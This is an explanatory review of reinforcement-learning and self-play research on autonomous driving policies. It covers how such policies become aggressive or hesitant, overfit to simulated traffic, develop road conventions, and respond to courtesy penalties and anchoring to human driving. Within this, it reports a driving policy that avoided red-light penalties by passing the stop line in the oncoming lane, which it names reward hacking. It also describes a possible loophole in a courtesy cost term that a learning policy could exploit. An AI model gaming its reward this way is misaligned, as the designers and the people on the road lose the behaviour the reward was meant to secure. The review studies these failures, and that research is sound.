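Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, measured how much a trained policy depends on the traffic around it. Their benchmark, BehaviorBench, starts each test from a scene Waymo recorded on real roads. The planner under test drives one car, and the other vehicles behave as one of eight kinds of traffic. The benchmark has two sets of 1,000 scenes. One set was drawn at random, and the other contains the most interactive scenes, ranked by features such as crossing paths, short times to collision and many cars nearby.

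The most relevant planner was trained with PPO in self-play, with copies of the policy driving all the cars. It received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal position and penalties for leaving the road or colliding, but the reward did not account for anyone else's interests. Training ran for 100 billion steps of a tenth of a second each, or about 300 years of driving.

Copies of this policy also form one kind of traffic. The others are IDM cars, log replay, a network called SMART that imitates recorded human driving, and four kinds based on a single policy that can drive in different styles. These four are "aggressive", "normal", "cautious" and a mixture of all three. The aggressive style comes from a low collision penalty of 0.2, compared with 3.0 for the normal and cautious styles.

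A planner scores zero in a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise the score depends on comfort and on how well the car keeps to its lane. For the PPO planner on the interactive set, the results were:

| Surrounding traffic | Score (out of 100) | At-fault collisions | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of itself (PPO) | 59.5 | 0.5% | 96.9% |
| Aggressive | 58.4 | 0.9% | 96.2% |
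| Normal | 54.1 | 3.4% | 88.8% |
| Mixture of styles | 51.5 | 3.1% | 86.8% |
| SMART | 48.5 | 4.6% | 81.5% |
| IDM | 46.7 | 4.0% | 80.2% |
| Cautious | 44.3 | 5.9% | 76.0% |
| Log replay | 38.8 | 21.2% | 63.7% |

In 1,000 scenes, the planner caused 5 collisions when driving among copies of itself, 40 among IDM cars and 212 in log replay. These gaps are too large to come from chance variation between scenes. On the random set, the rates were lower but followed the same order, at 0.3, 1.4 and 9.5 per cent.

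The other planners' results suggest that recorded traffic isn't simply harder for everyone. An IDM planner caused 17 collisions among IDM cars and 36 in log replay. PDM, a rule-based planner that cannot change lanes, went from 17 to 31. SMART, used as a planner, improved from 143 to 87, probably because it had learned to drive like the people in the recordings. The comparison with the two rule-based planners is a little unfair, since they avoided collisions largely by staying still and reached the goal in at most a quarter of these scenes. But no other planner's collision rate rose as much as the PPO planner's, which went up by 17 percentage points, as one would expect of a driver that relies on others to get out of its way.

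Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that self-play policies overfit to their training opponents. Longer training did not help. In versions saved throughout training, the policy's collision rate among IDM cars stayed about ten times its rate among copies of itself, with no steady improvement. Adding reward terms for matters such as comfort and lane position widened the difference. They trained only once with each reward and give no error bars, so a second network might do somewhat better or worse. The pattern across eight kinds of traffic is harder to attribute to an unlucky run.

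In the table, the planner crashed more often in cautious traffic than in any other traffic that reacts, and six times as often as among aggressive drivers. If it had only learned to depend on others giving way, it should have done best in cautious traffic. It seems to have overfitted to its own copies, which move briskly, and to misjudge drivers who hesitate. The log replay result does fit dependence on yielding, so both problems probably contributed to the crashes.

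### What the benchmark argues about IDM traffic

Distelzweig and colleagues also argue that a policy trained in IDM traffic, which they call predictable and cooperative, can learn "to exploit IDM-specific dynamics" instead of learning to drive among other people. Researchers often train policies in this traffic, and most benchmarks use it too.

The reasoning is sound, and the arithmetic on reaction times makes it concrete. But the experiments do not test it, because no planner in the comparison trained on IDM traffic. Two follow hand-written rules, SMART learned by imitation, and the PPO policy trained among copies of itself. The experiments show that a self-play policy does badly among IDM cars, but not whether an IDM-trained policy does badly among other drivers.

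The IDM cars in the benchmark may not be typical, either. The paper lists 2 m/s² as their "maximum deceleration", but in the IDM formula that value is the comfortable deceleration. If the simulator also enforces it as a cap, a follower closing at 8 m/s needs 16 m to avoid a collision, and these cars are much less able to avoid collisions than IDM cars usually are.

The benchmark also doesn't record how hard the other cars brake. The closest evidence comes from nuPlan's standard test, where a version of the PPO planner trained on nuPlan's maps scored 62.5 out of 100 for time to collision, compared with 93.8 for PDM. This suggests that the PPO planner leaves small safety margins. However, nuPlan's measure ignores vehicles behind the planner's car, so it doesn't show how they were affected.

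Results from a hybrid planner suggest a possible remedy. The planner normally follows PDM, but when PDM finds no acceptable path, it simulates the PPO policy's eight highest-ranked actions for one second each, assuming every other car keeps its present speed, and picks the best. Among IDM cars on the interactive set, it caused 5 collisions, compared with 40 for the PPO policy alone, but reached its goal less often (66.7 against 80.2 per cent). In log replay it still caused 146 collisions. The check rules out actions that work only if another driver reacts within the next second, but probably not those that depend on a later reaction. PDM also does much of the driving, so the improvement is not all due to the check.

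### Training among drivers who may refuse

Lee, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Driving Policy Learning with Guided Meta Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to testing the claim about IDM traffic. Their ego vehicle turns left from a side road into a two-lane road with no traffic lights. Its reward depends only on reaching the goal, failing (by crashing or leaving the road) and speed. The team compared two policies trained only among IDM cars with one trained half the time among IDM cars and half among more varied drivers. The policy trained in mixed traffic has the same network design as the better IDM-only policy, so these two differ mainly in their training traffic.

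To create the varied drivers, they trained a single policy with the reward

driver's reward = own reward + β · ego vehicle's reward

and drew β at random between −1 and 3. A driver with a negative β gains by keeping the ego vehicle out, and one with a high β gains by letting it in. Training on the whole range at once did not produce sensible aggressive drivers. The team therefore first trained separate policies at five fixed values of β and then had the general policy imitate them near those values.

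The better IDM-trained policy did well among IDM cars but had a high collision rate among the learned drivers. The policy trained on mixed traffic did better with unfamiliar drivers, including some with β as low as −3. Lee and colleagues report these rates only in a bar chart, but they also plot one difficult scene. In that scene, the IDM-trained car pushes into a narrow gap between two vehicles and crashes. The car trained on mixed traffic waits until the aggressive drivers have passed, then turns in front of two conservative ones.

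This is the best evidence here that traffic affects aggression separately from the reward, because the two cars had the same reward and only one forced its way in. But it is a single scene, which the team chose to illustrate their method's advantage. The test also allowed β to be as low as −3, so some of the drivers may have been more hostile than any in training, and the cars moved at no more than 3 m/s, much slower than in a motorway merge.

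*Zero-shot Transfer Learning of Driving Policy via Socially Adversarial Traffic Flow* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2023) makes traffic hostile in a subtler way than earlier work, which trained background cars to attack the ego vehicle. In dense traffic, such attacks are too strong to learn from, and they stop the attackers from driving normally. Zhang and colleagues first trained background drivers who each knew everyone's social value orientation, an angle that represents how selfish or altruistic a driver is. They then froze the drivers' skills and trained an adversary to give them false angles, rewarding it by whatever amount the ego vehicle lost. A background driver still drives competently but may, for instance, mistake a selfish ego vehicle for an altruistic one and keep going.

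They tested six policies in four road layouts, with 8,000 episodes for each combination, or 192,000 in total. They report that the policy trained in their traffic did significantly better in almost all the traffic that was new to it. The large number of episodes reduces the effect of chance in testing, but not in training.

### More careful, or only more selective?

Both methods change the chance that cutting in fails, but the reward still ignores the driver behind. Suppose, in the merge calculation, that one driver in ten never brakes for the ego vehicle and that the policy cannot tell which one. Cutting in is then worth 0.9 · 4 − 0.1 · 2,000, or about −196, so the policy waits for everybody.

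If drivers who will yield ease off the accelerator a moment beforehand, and that sign is right at least 99.8 per cent of the time, the policy can cut in on the nine in ten who yield and wait for the tenth to pass. It gains 3.6 on average per encounter and crashes less than a policy trained only among IDM cars, but each driver who yields still loses 6.

Lee and colleagues' car seems to have learned to tell which drivers would give way. Its network infers each driver's disposition from their recent movements, and in the plotted scene the car waited for the aggressive drivers and went ahead of the conservative ones. The training traffic encouraged this, because β was spread evenly between −1 and 3, so three drivers in four were better off when the ego vehicle did well. Human drivers also go ahead of those they expect to give way, and at a busy junction that may be the only way to get out. Crosato's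 selfish car did the same with pedestrians who had noticed it.

Varied traffic probably reduces the most dangerous kind of aggression, which depends on another driver's reflexes. Testing whether it reduces other kinds would require recording how hard the yielding drivers brake, but these studies instead report the ego vehicle's successes and failures.

Training against more realistic simulated drivers may not produce a better policy. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, trained policies in highway-env against several driver models fitted to recordings from German motorways. The standard measures of how closely a model resembles human driving did not consistently predict how well the resulting policies performed. Even when the team knew how the test drivers would behave, training against drivers that behaved differently sometimes worked better.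 However, the policies' objective was for the ego vehicle to drive fast and safely, so a driver model could count as good for training and still produce a car that makes others brake.

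## Do policies still become aggressive when all the drivers are learning?

A car that follows the Intelligent Driver Model never competes for a gap, so a policy trained among such cars learns that pushing in works. In self-play, copies of the same learning policy drive all or most of the vehicles, so the car behind is also trying to get ahead. Some self-play policies whose rewards gave no weight to other drivers' delay or braking have still learned to queue, keep to lanes and take turns at junctions, and others have become too hesitant to finish their trips. These results are the best evidence that a selfish reward is not enough on its own to make a car aggressive.

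### When the follower is a copy

One network usually controls every car. At each step, it chooses each car's action from that car's own observation, and the training algorithm updates it with the experience of all the cars. As the network learns to merge, it therefore also learns to deal with merging cars.

Early in training, the copies of the policy brake unreliably, so a car that cuts in often crashes and the policy learns to leave more room. But the follower also receives a collision penalty in a crash, so it learns to brake. Once followers brake reliably, cutting in increases reward again, so self-play discourages relying on other drivers only until those drivers learn to brake.

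The merge, modelled as a game of chicken, has two stable outcomes, and self-play can settle into either. The two cars' payoffs add up to −2 if the merging car goes and the follower brakes, and to 0 if the merging car waits. Training doesn't favour the higher total, because the algorithm normally credits each car only with its own return. The follower's loss therefore changes how the network drives as a follower, but not how it merges.

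Self-play can also produce timid cars. Suppose two copies meet head-on where the road is wide enough for only one, and nothing distinguishes them. Going first is worth 4 to either car, a crash costs each of them 2,000, and every second in which both wait costs each of them 1. (These numbers are invented too.) If each car goes with probability p in any given second, going and waiting are equally good when

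4 − 2,004p = −(1 − p) / p

which gives a p of about 2.3 per cent. This is the only stable behaviour that both cars can share. The standoff then lasts about 22 seconds on average, and roughly one in 86 ends in a crash. Any rule about who goes first would end it at once, so even selfish drivers gain from having a convention.

### Seven road rules that nobody wrote

Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, tested whether such conventions would appear without instruction. They trained simulated cars with PPO at junctions and on highways. A car earned 1 for reaching its destination and lost 1 for a collision or for leaving the road, with small penalties for jerky control and for the distance still to go. Both cars in a collision received the penalty, whichever caused it, so a car that cut in and got hit from behind would be penalized too.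 nuPlan's at-fault rule does not ensure this.

They report seven conventions:

| Convention | What the trained cars did |
|---|---|
| Traffic lights | Stopped for one of the signal's states, more consistently in denser traffic |
| Lanes | With eight cars, kept to two lanes on the right-hand side of the road |
| Right of way | Left a junction in order of arrival about 85 per cent of the time |
| Signalling | Used a one-bit message to tell the car behind where they were heading |
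| Fast lanes | Sorted themselves by speed, with the faster cars on the right |
| Following distance | Kept a safe distance 98.45 per cent of the time |
| Crosswalks | Mostly stayed far enough from pedestrians to be able to stop |

The traffic lights show how arbitrary these rules can be. The cars received the light's state as a number with no assigned meaning, and the team had to watch the trained cars to find out which number they treated as "go".

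Crowding and imperfect sensing had the most effect on whether cars learned to follow road rules. A car with the junction to itself had no need to follow the signals. Pal and colleagues randomly deleted some of the readings from each car's simulated laser scanner. Cars kept to lanes more consistently when they lost 25 or 50 per cent of the readings, but training worked poorly at 75 per cent. The team says that cars with exact knowledge of the map and of each other drive in "qualitatively aggressive and un-humanlike ways".

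The reward was not especially strict. Suppose a car halfway to its destination could save 5 per cent of its allotted time by forcing its way through a junction. Without discounting, that would add 0.025 to its reward and a crash would subtract about 1.9, so the break-even crash risk is about 1.3 per cent, compared with 1.9 per cent in the earlier highway-env example. The more likely explanation is that noise and crowding changed the risk. A car that misses half of what its scanner should detect can't pick out the moments when pushing through is almost safe, as a car that sees everything can, so it does better to rely on lights and lanes.

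These experiments provide little evidence about cutting in, because the cars could hardly do it. In four of the seven, each car followed a fixed track and controlled only its acceleration. In the lane experiments, each car chose a path at the start and had to keep to it, which Pal and colleagues acknowledge rules out lane changes.

Their measure of safe following is also lenient. It counts a gap as safe if the car behind, braking as hard as it can, could slow to the leader's speed before hitting it, with no allowance for reaction time. The merge from the opening section would count as safe, since it left 12 m and a follower that can brake at 8 m/s² needs only 4 m. Even so, the trained cars broke this limit about three and a half times as often as human drivers in recorded traffic (1.55 against 0.44 per cent).

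The learning may also not have been purely selfish. Each car's reward covered only its own trip, but the team states its objective as the highest total return across all cars. A car would have had some incentive to avoid hindering the others if the updates followed that total, but not if they used its own return.

### When pushing others aside costs nothing

Competition for scarce resources can make learners more aggressive. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained two self-interested learners to collect apples in a small grid world. Each player could fire a beam that took the other out of the game for a while. Firing earned no direct reward, but it left more apples for the player who fired. The players mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful, but fired much more often when apples were scarce. A "sequential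 social dilemma" is a situation that unfolds over many steps, in which each player is tempted to act selfishly but both do worse if both do so.

Scarcity probably has opposite effects in the two settings because aggression carries different risks. A player who fires loses little more than a moment of collecting, whereas a driver who forces a way into a full junction may crash and lose the rest of the trip. Crowding makes going first more valuable in both settings, but at a junction it also makes a crash more likely.

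A motorway merge lies somewhere in between. If followers brake reliably, the ego vehicle loses almost nothing by cutting in, just as an agent loses almost nothing by firing the beam. Self-interested learners could therefore become more aggressive as a motorway fills up, even if they become more orderly at a junction. Pal's experiments can't test this because the cars did not change lanes.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) studied a setting closer to ordinary driving in *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization* (CoPO). They trained crowds of cars in MetaDrive on layouts such as junctions, roundabouts and bottlenecks. Cars that learned only from their own reward did worse overall than cars whose training also gave weight to their neighbours' rewards, so selfish learning missed some possible coordination. But the lower score doesn't show whether the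 selfish cars were too aggressive or too hesitant.

### A billion kilometres among copies

The most impressive self-play results come from Gigaflow, a simulator and training system developed at Apple. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used it to train one policy with PPO for 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving. Training took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. Each simulated world held up to 150 road users, and the policy controlled all the moving ones, including lorries, cyclists and pedestrians. Training used no recordings of human driving.

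The reward encouraged reaching a goal, avoiding collisions and staying centred in the lane, and penalised running red lights or stop signs and accelerating harshly. It had no term for delaying other people or making them brake. Zipper merges, in which cars from two lanes take turns, still appeared, as did orderly driving at roundabouts and at junctions without signals.

Gigaflow's traffic is more varied than plain self-play because of reward conditioning. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), who adapted the method in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, give it in a compact form. The reward of car i is a weighted sum,

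Rᵢ = cᵢ₁ · R₁ + cᵢ₂ · R₂ + …

where R₁, R₂ and so on are terms such as collisions or comfort. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws new weights for every car and supplies them to the policy as an input. A single network thus learns many driving styles, and an engineer can choose one afterwards by setting the weights.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes how far apart these styles can be in a similar system that the team built at the University of Tartu in Estonia. The system draws a collision weight C between 0 and 1 for each car, and a crash at speed v (in m/s) subtracts C · (1 + 0.1v) from the car's reward. Reaching a waypoint adds 0.25, and a route has at most eight. In a crash at 10 m/s, a car with a C of 1 loses 2, the same as the reward for all eight waypoints, while a car with a C of 0.1 loses only 0.2, less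 than the reward for one. A car with a C below 0.5 also keeps driving after a crash, so it can still collect later rewards.

Careless cars of this kind make it risky to rely on other drivers. In Tartu's training traffic, 49 per cent of collisions involved a car with a collision weight below 0.1, although such cars appear in only about a fifth of all possible pairs. The other car's weight made little difference, so a careful driver had limited ability to avoid a careless one. In Gigaflow, each car observes its own weights but not those of other cars. It can't know in advance which drivers will give way, so even a selfish policy has a reason to leave room.

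On three public benchmarks, Gigaflow's policy beat the best earlier systems, including ones built for a particular benchmark. It collided in 15 of 1,118 scenarios in nuPlan and 187 of 44,097 in Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo's recordings. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed every collision and judged that their policy could have avoided only five, all in Waymax. They attributed 104 of the others to the simulated traffic, which sometimes swerved into the car, and most of the rest to scenes that began with vehicles or pedestrians overlapping.

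This is strong evidence that a policy whose reward ignores other drivers can drive without crashing, but weaker evidence about aggression. Variants of the Intelligent Driver Model controlled the surrounding vehicles, although the team describes these tests as driving among human drivers. In Waymax, those vehicles follow paths recorded from human drivers and adjust their speed by formula. A pushy merge among such cars would rarely appear in a count of collisions.

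Reward conditioning doesn't always help, either. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) added Gigaflow-style conditioning to an ordinary self-play policy, and the share of drives that reached the goal without a collision fell from 99.3 to 94.7 per cent. They trained for 1.5 billion steps, compared with more than a trillion for Gigaflow, so the policy may have needed more training to learn so many driving styles.

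Marvi and colleagues also tried a more direct way of making the traffic awkward. They rewarded half of the cars for confusing their neighbours, measured by how unsure the neighbours' networks became. The resulting policy collided with recorded cars in 9.5 per cent of nuPlan tests. The ordinary self-play policy did so in 9.6 per cent, so awkward company made no clear difference. (The paper's collision and goal rates can't all be shares of the same set of drives, so these figures are rough.)

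### Cars that wait too long

Self-play does not necessarily make a driving policy aggressive. In *CounterPlay*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a policy trained with 100 billion steps of self-play. They ran it in the eight kinds of traffic from BehaviorBench, using scenes with a lot of interaction and the "normal" setting of the policy's reward weights. It ran out of time in 23.1 per cent of the tests and caused a collision in 3.8 per cent. In many of the failures, it kept yielding or got stuck in a deadlock.

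Switching the same policy to its aggressive setting raised its benchmark score from 58.5 to 69.9 out of 100, while at-fault collisions rose only from 3.75 to 4.38 per cent. So although the policy was trained with a reward that ignored other drivers, it had been giving way too much to get its best score.

The standoff calculation suggests one reason the cars wait. When two copies of a policy have no cue about which should go first, each learns to go only rarely. Testing can make this worse if the car always takes its most likely action, as it did in Wei and colleagues' tests. A car that had learned to go 2 per cent of the time would then never go. Real scenes usually contain some cue about who should go first, so this can explain only part of the waiting.

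The researchers made the policy bolder where it had failed. The simulator returned to a point some seconds before the failure, and the car tried again in five styles, from cautious to aggressive. If a retry reached the goal without causing another vehicle to crash or leave the road, the policy learned to copy it. After this extra training, the car completed 46 per cent of the interactive tests in which it had previously timed out. At-fault collisions also fell, to 2.6 per cent.

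The check on other vehicles covers crashes but not braking, so some of the trips recovered by retrying may have forced other drivers to brake hard. Wei and colleagues say that outcomes for other vehicles still need to be measured.

### Copies agree on priority, but not on the human rule

The Tartu team went further than most in checking who gives way to whom. They trained the policy on a detailed map of the city, with 436 km of lanes, and didn't penalize it for crossing a stop line. The map uses one kind of line for both stop and give-way signs, and most signs in Tartu are give-way signs, where a driver needs to stop only if somebody is coming.

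The team then tested the policy in CARLA, which requires a full stop at stop signs, and watched recordings of 117 violations. In 62 per cent, the car had nobody to yield to. In another 24 per cent, it stopped for another vehicle, but not at the line. In the remaining 14 per cent, or about 16 cases, it failed to stop and created a danger.

The team also traced about 84 per cent of the 110 red-light violations to a difference in how the two simulators define running a light. In the other 16 per cent, the car avoided the penalty by moving into the oncoming lane. The simulated stop line spans only the lane that enters the junction, so the car could pass it on the wrong side without losing reward. This is called reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designer did not intend.

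In the most informative test, Sisask and colleagues staged 63 encounters between two copies of the policy, one on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line, timed so that they would collide if both kept their speed. None ended in a collision, but in 59 per cent the car on the main road gave way to the car from the side road. When the team hid the stop lines from the policy, the outcome changed in only one of the 63 encounters.

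The two copies always agreed on who would go first, but the sign had almost no effect on which one did. A split of 37 to 26 is about what a coin toss would produce. The copies probably relied on some detail of position or speed that both had learned to interpret in the same way.

This works well among copies of the policy, but a human driver on the main road expects the other car to wait. If the policy emerged from the side road as it did in those 37 encounters, that driver would have to brake or swerve. Other people would experience this as aggressive driving, even though the policy was following a convention that had always worked in training. Pal's fast lanes carry the same risk because the faster cars kept to the right, where drivers in most countries expect slower traffic.

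The tests don't show whether the side-road car would have stopped if the other car had kept coming. Tartu's Waymax results suggest that it sometimes misjudges whether another vehicle will give way. In 11 per cent of the 56 failures that the team reviewed, the car moved into another vehicle's lane and that vehicle hit it from the side or from behind. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies rely too heavily on other vehicles cooperating. Consistent with this, BehaviorBench's self-play planner crashed far more often among recorded cars than among copies of itself.

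With pedestrians, the policy behaved much like Crosato's selfish car, giving way more often to people who would not give way themselves. It stopped for 39 per cent of those waiting at a crosswalk. When a pedestrian walked across without stopping, it yielded 85 per cent of the time, mostly by passing behind them. The pedestrians in Tartu's training followed fixed paths and never reacted to a car, so the policy had good reason to yield once they were moving.

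It is unclear how far these findings apply to other self-play systems. Tartu's main policy had about a tenth as many parameters as Gigaflow's and trained on 57 years of driving instead of 9,500. On the same CARLA routes, Gigaflow's policy ran almost no stop signs or red lights. The difference may come partly from scale and partly from the rewards. The Gigaflow paper mentions a penalty for running stop signs, though Sisask and colleagues find its description of the penalty inconsistent.

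### Tying self-play to human driving

More self-play will not necessarily teach a policy the convention that people use, because copies of the policy can coordinate perfectly on a different one. Recordings of human driving show which convention people use, so some researchers keep the self-play but penalise the policy for straying too far from what people do.

Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACER*, begin with a large model trained to predict human driving from recordings. Self-play then maximises

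PPO objective − β · KL(policy ‖ human model)

The KL divergence measures how much the policy's choice of actions differs from the human model's in the same situation, and β sets the weight given to that difference. Suppose the human model cuts in once in 1,000 times in some situation, and the policy does so half the time. If the only two actions are cutting in and waiting, the divergence is about 2.8. It would be zero if the policy also cut in once in 1,000 times. The method can discourage a manoeuvre without anyone defining what is rude about it. A second term in the reward, which Chang and colleagues found less useful, rewards the policy for individual actions that have a high probability under the human model.

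They compared SPACeR with self-play on a plain task reward and with Human-Regularised PPO (HR-PPO), an earlier method by Cornelisse and Vinitsky that uses a smaller model of human driving. All the policies drove in scenes from Waymo's recordings, and they scored higher the more closely their behaviour matched people's. CAT-K, in the last row, learns mainly by imitation.

| Method | Overall realism | Speed and acceleration | Interactions | Distance from recorded path |
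|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | 0.710 | 0.327 | 0.751 | 12.7 m |
| HR-PPO | 0.716 | 0.341 | 0.756 | 12.3 m |
| SPACeR | 0.741 | 0.411 | 0.779 | 4.1 m |
| CAT-K | 0.766 | 0.490 | 0.792 | 1.5 m |

Anchoring self-play to the large model made the driving noticeably more human-like, especially in how cars speed up and slow down, while HR-PPO barely improved on plain self-play. Chang and colleagues say that rewards for reaching a goal encourage cars to accelerate unnaturally. After anchoring the policy, they could drop the goal reward without making the driving less realistic.

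A realistic driver is not necessarily considerate, because people cut in too, and a policy that copies them faithfully will do so about as often. The score also rewards similarity to one particular recording. In one example, the recorded driver turned into a car park, and the simulated car lost points for continuing along the road, although it drove perfectly well. None of the columns measures how hard the cars made each other brake.

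Anchoring also changes the surrounding traffic, because every car in SPACeR's training runs the anchored policy. A car on the main road is more likely to hold its speed, as a person would, so pulling out in front of it becomes riskier. Any reduction in aggression could therefore come from the penalty on the ego vehicle's own actions or from the other cars being less likely to slow down for it. Training one anchored car among unanchored ones, and one unanchored car among anchored ones, would separate the two effects.

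Adding the anchor late seems to help less. For comparison, Wei and colleagues trained their hesitant self-play policy for another billion steps with a human-anchoring penalty adapted from a method called SPICED. It averaged 58.7 on the interactive scenes, the same as with an equal amount of ordinary self-play, and did slightly better on randomly chosen scenes (69.9 against 68.2). The extra training was only 1 per cent of what the policy had already received, which may not be enough to replace an established convention.

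Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) prefer to train without human data. In *TerraZero*, they argue that anchoring limits what a policy can discover by keeping it close to recordings in which dangerous situations are rare. They trained by self-play on real maps and added rule-based road users, such as parked cars and jaywalking pedestrians. They report that the resulting policy is about as realistic as the best anchored policy on the same kind of test. If so, varied traffic may provide some of the benefit of human recordings, although that test doesn't measure whether a car on a side road would wait.

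## What changes when other drivers' interests enter the reward?

A policy anchored to recorded driving will, at best, treat other drivers about as well as the people in the recordings did. Designers can also penalize the policy directly for the trouble it causes other drivers. In simulation, cars trained with such a penalty leave more room when they merge, and sometimes wait where a car whose reward ignores other drivers would go. The penalty is hard to set because nobody can directly measure the trouble caused to another driver, and there is no neutral way to weigh it against the ego vehicle's progress.

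### A charge for leaving someone worse off

The courtesy term of Sun and colleagues penalises the ego vehicle for raising another driver's cost. Their car minimises a cost, which amounts to maximising a reward with the sign reversed:

total cost = own cost + λ · max(0, other driver's cost − that driver's cost in a comparison case)

The other driver's cost function has the same terms as the car's own, and λ sets the weight of courtesy. Sun and colleagues subtract the other driver's cost in the comparison case so that the car is not penalized for trouble it did not cause. They expect that penalizing it for such trouble would make it too cautious.

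The floor at zero changes what the car does, because the car gains nothing by helping the other driver further once that driver is no worse off than in the comparison case. Subtracting the comparison cost alone would not affect the car's choice, because that cost is the same whichever action it now picks. Sun and colleagues justify the floor with prospect theory, which holds that people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Strictly, that would support a smaller credit for helping rather than none.

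In the merge calculation, the ego vehicle gained about 2 on average by cutting in, and the follower lost about 8. If waiting leaves the follower undisturbed, the car cuts in when λ is below 0.25 and waits when it is above. This threshold corresponds to a social value orientation (SVO) of about 14°.

### Worse off than what?

Sun and colleagues tried three comparison cases. In the first, the ego vehicle is absent from the road. In the second, it does whatever suits the other driver best. In the third, it carries on as before, for instance by holding its speed.

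For a lane change in front of someone who wants to keep a steady speed, all three give the same answer, since in each of them the driver continues undisturbed. They come apart when a human driver wants to turn right into a road along which the ego vehicle is approaching from the left. Suppose the driver loses 3 seconds if the ego vehicle goes first, the ego vehicle loses 2 seconds if it slows down, and λ is 1. (The numbers are invented, but the choices match Sun and colleagues' simulations.)

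| Comparison case | Driver's loss in that case | Total cost if the ego vehicle goes first | Total cost if it slows down | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0 | 3 | 2 | Slows down |
| Fully helpful | 0 | 3 | 2 | Slows down |
| Carries on as before | 3 | 0 | 2 | Goes first |

In the third case, the driver would have had to wait anyway, so going first leaves nobody worse off by that standard. Going first and yielding can therefore both count as courteous at the same junction.

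In the fully helpful case, the courtesy term becomes ordinary SVO weighting. No behaviour can leave the other driver better off than perfect help, so the floor never applies, and the car minimises its own cost plus λ times the other driver's. The third case is closer to how people usually think about traffic, since they don't blame a car already travelling along a road for making others wait to join it.

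But the third case has a loophole. The planner looks only one second ahead and updates "as before" every tenth of a second. Suppose the car begins to drift sideways so gently that it will not affect the follower for two seconds. The first movement is not penalized because the harm is more than a second away. By the time the follower has to brake, "as before" already includes the drift, so continuing it is not penalized either. Sun and colleagues did not test for this, but a policy trained by trial and error on the same term could well learn to do it. Fixing the comparison case at the start of the encounter would prevent this.

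### What the courteous planner did

Sun and colleagues ran their simulations at one-tenth scale. In the first lane change, both cars started at the equivalent of 31 km/h. With a moderate λ, the car left a larger gap than the selfish car had when it cut in, so the other driver did not have to brake hard. With a high λ, the other driver could hold a steady speed. When both cars started slightly faster, at about 32 km/h, the courteous car slowed down and merged behind. At a junction, it waited in the middle until the oncoming driver had passed and then turned left.

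These results mostly confirm that the planner works. An exact optimiser never accepts more of a cost when its weight increases, so the driver's inconvenience had to fall as λ rose. The simulated human also responded exactly as the planner assumed, because Sun and colleagues gave the car that driver's cost function. A harder test would use drivers whose preferences differ from the car's model of them.

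The ego vehicle may still inconvenience drivers whom the term leaves out. In another simulation, an obstacle forced the ego vehicle to use the oncoming lane while a human driver approached in that lane and a third car followed behind the ego vehicle. With a high enough λ, the ego vehicle reversed to block the third car until the human had passed, because its cost function counted the human driver's inconvenience but not the third car's. Sun and colleagues concede that this behavior may not be practical on real roads, and that being courteous to many people at once remains an unsolved problem.

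This car is a planner and does not learn by trial and error. To give a learning policy the same incentive, a simulator would have to calculate the comparison case at every step, such as how the follower would accelerate if the ego vehicle were not there. This is easy when the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) controls the followers, but the resulting penalty is crude because these followers overreact to mild cut-ins. The penalty for their braking would be nearly the same for a mild cut-in as for a dangerous one, so training would do little to favor the mild one.

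### Are human drivers courteous?

If people already take something like a courtesy cost into account when they drive, designers could estimate λ from recordings instead of inventing it. Sun and colleagues took 153 left lane changes from Interstate 80 in California and used inverse reinforcement learning to fit two cost functions, one with the courtesy term and one without, to 100 of them. They then used each function to plan the other 53 lane changes. Compared with the selfish plans, the courteous ones were closer to the paths people drove and left larger gaps for the driver behind.

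Those 53 lane changes were not used in the fitting, so the improvement is not just a result of fitting an extra parameter. It is less certain that the improvement reflects courtesy, because adding the term also changed the other weights. Relative to the weight on reaching the target lane, the weight on speed fell about a hundredfold and the weight on smooth acceleration rose about a hundredfold. Some of the gentler merging may therefore come from giving more weight to comfort and less to speed.

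Self-interest could also be mistaken for courtesy here. The selfish model's safety term depends on the distance to nearby cars and ignores how fast they are closing. If a driver avoids pulling out in front of a fast car only for fear of being hit, the courtesy term can explain that choice but the safety term can't. A fairer comparison would use a selfish model that accounts for closing speed.

Schwarting and colleagues used the SVO angle instead. For each candidate angle, their system predicts the path that a driver with that angle would choose, and the most likely angle is the one whose prediction best matches the observed path. They tested it on 92 merges from US Highway 101, measuring the squared error in predicted position:

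| Model of the other drivers | Error relative to the first row |
|---|---|
| Obstacles that keep to their lanes | 1.00 |
| Selfish drivers who respond to one another | 0.95 |
| Drivers with one fixed angle per encounter | 0.82 |
| Drivers with an angle that changes during the encounter | 0.75 |

Most of the improvement came from the angle and little from modelling the interaction alone. People seem to drive as though other drivers' outcomes matter to them, or at least assuming so gives better predictions of their driving.

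However, a driver's angle doesn't seem to be a fixed trait. In the merge that Schwarting and colleagues describe in detail, the driver in the main lane starts out selfish and leaves no gap, becomes more prosocial a few seconds later and drops back, then closes up and turns selfish again once the other car is in. The estimates are also informative only while the two cars affect each other. In a simulated merge with a true angle of 80°, the estimate was unreliable until the cars began to interact, and it drifted away from the true value again once the interaction ended.

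Merging drivers appear more competitive than other drivers, and the difference is statistically significant (P < 0.002), but the model's reward may understate how urgently they need to merge before their lane ends. If so, they will seem to care less about other people than they actually do.

In *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (2021), Letian Wang and colleagues reported that human drivers show courtesy even to those without right of way, and that such preferences vary between driving cultures. Some of this courtesy may again be prudence, since slowing for someone who might wrongly pull out also prevents a crash. The cultural differences make it harder to learn a single weight on other drivers' interests and use it everywhere.

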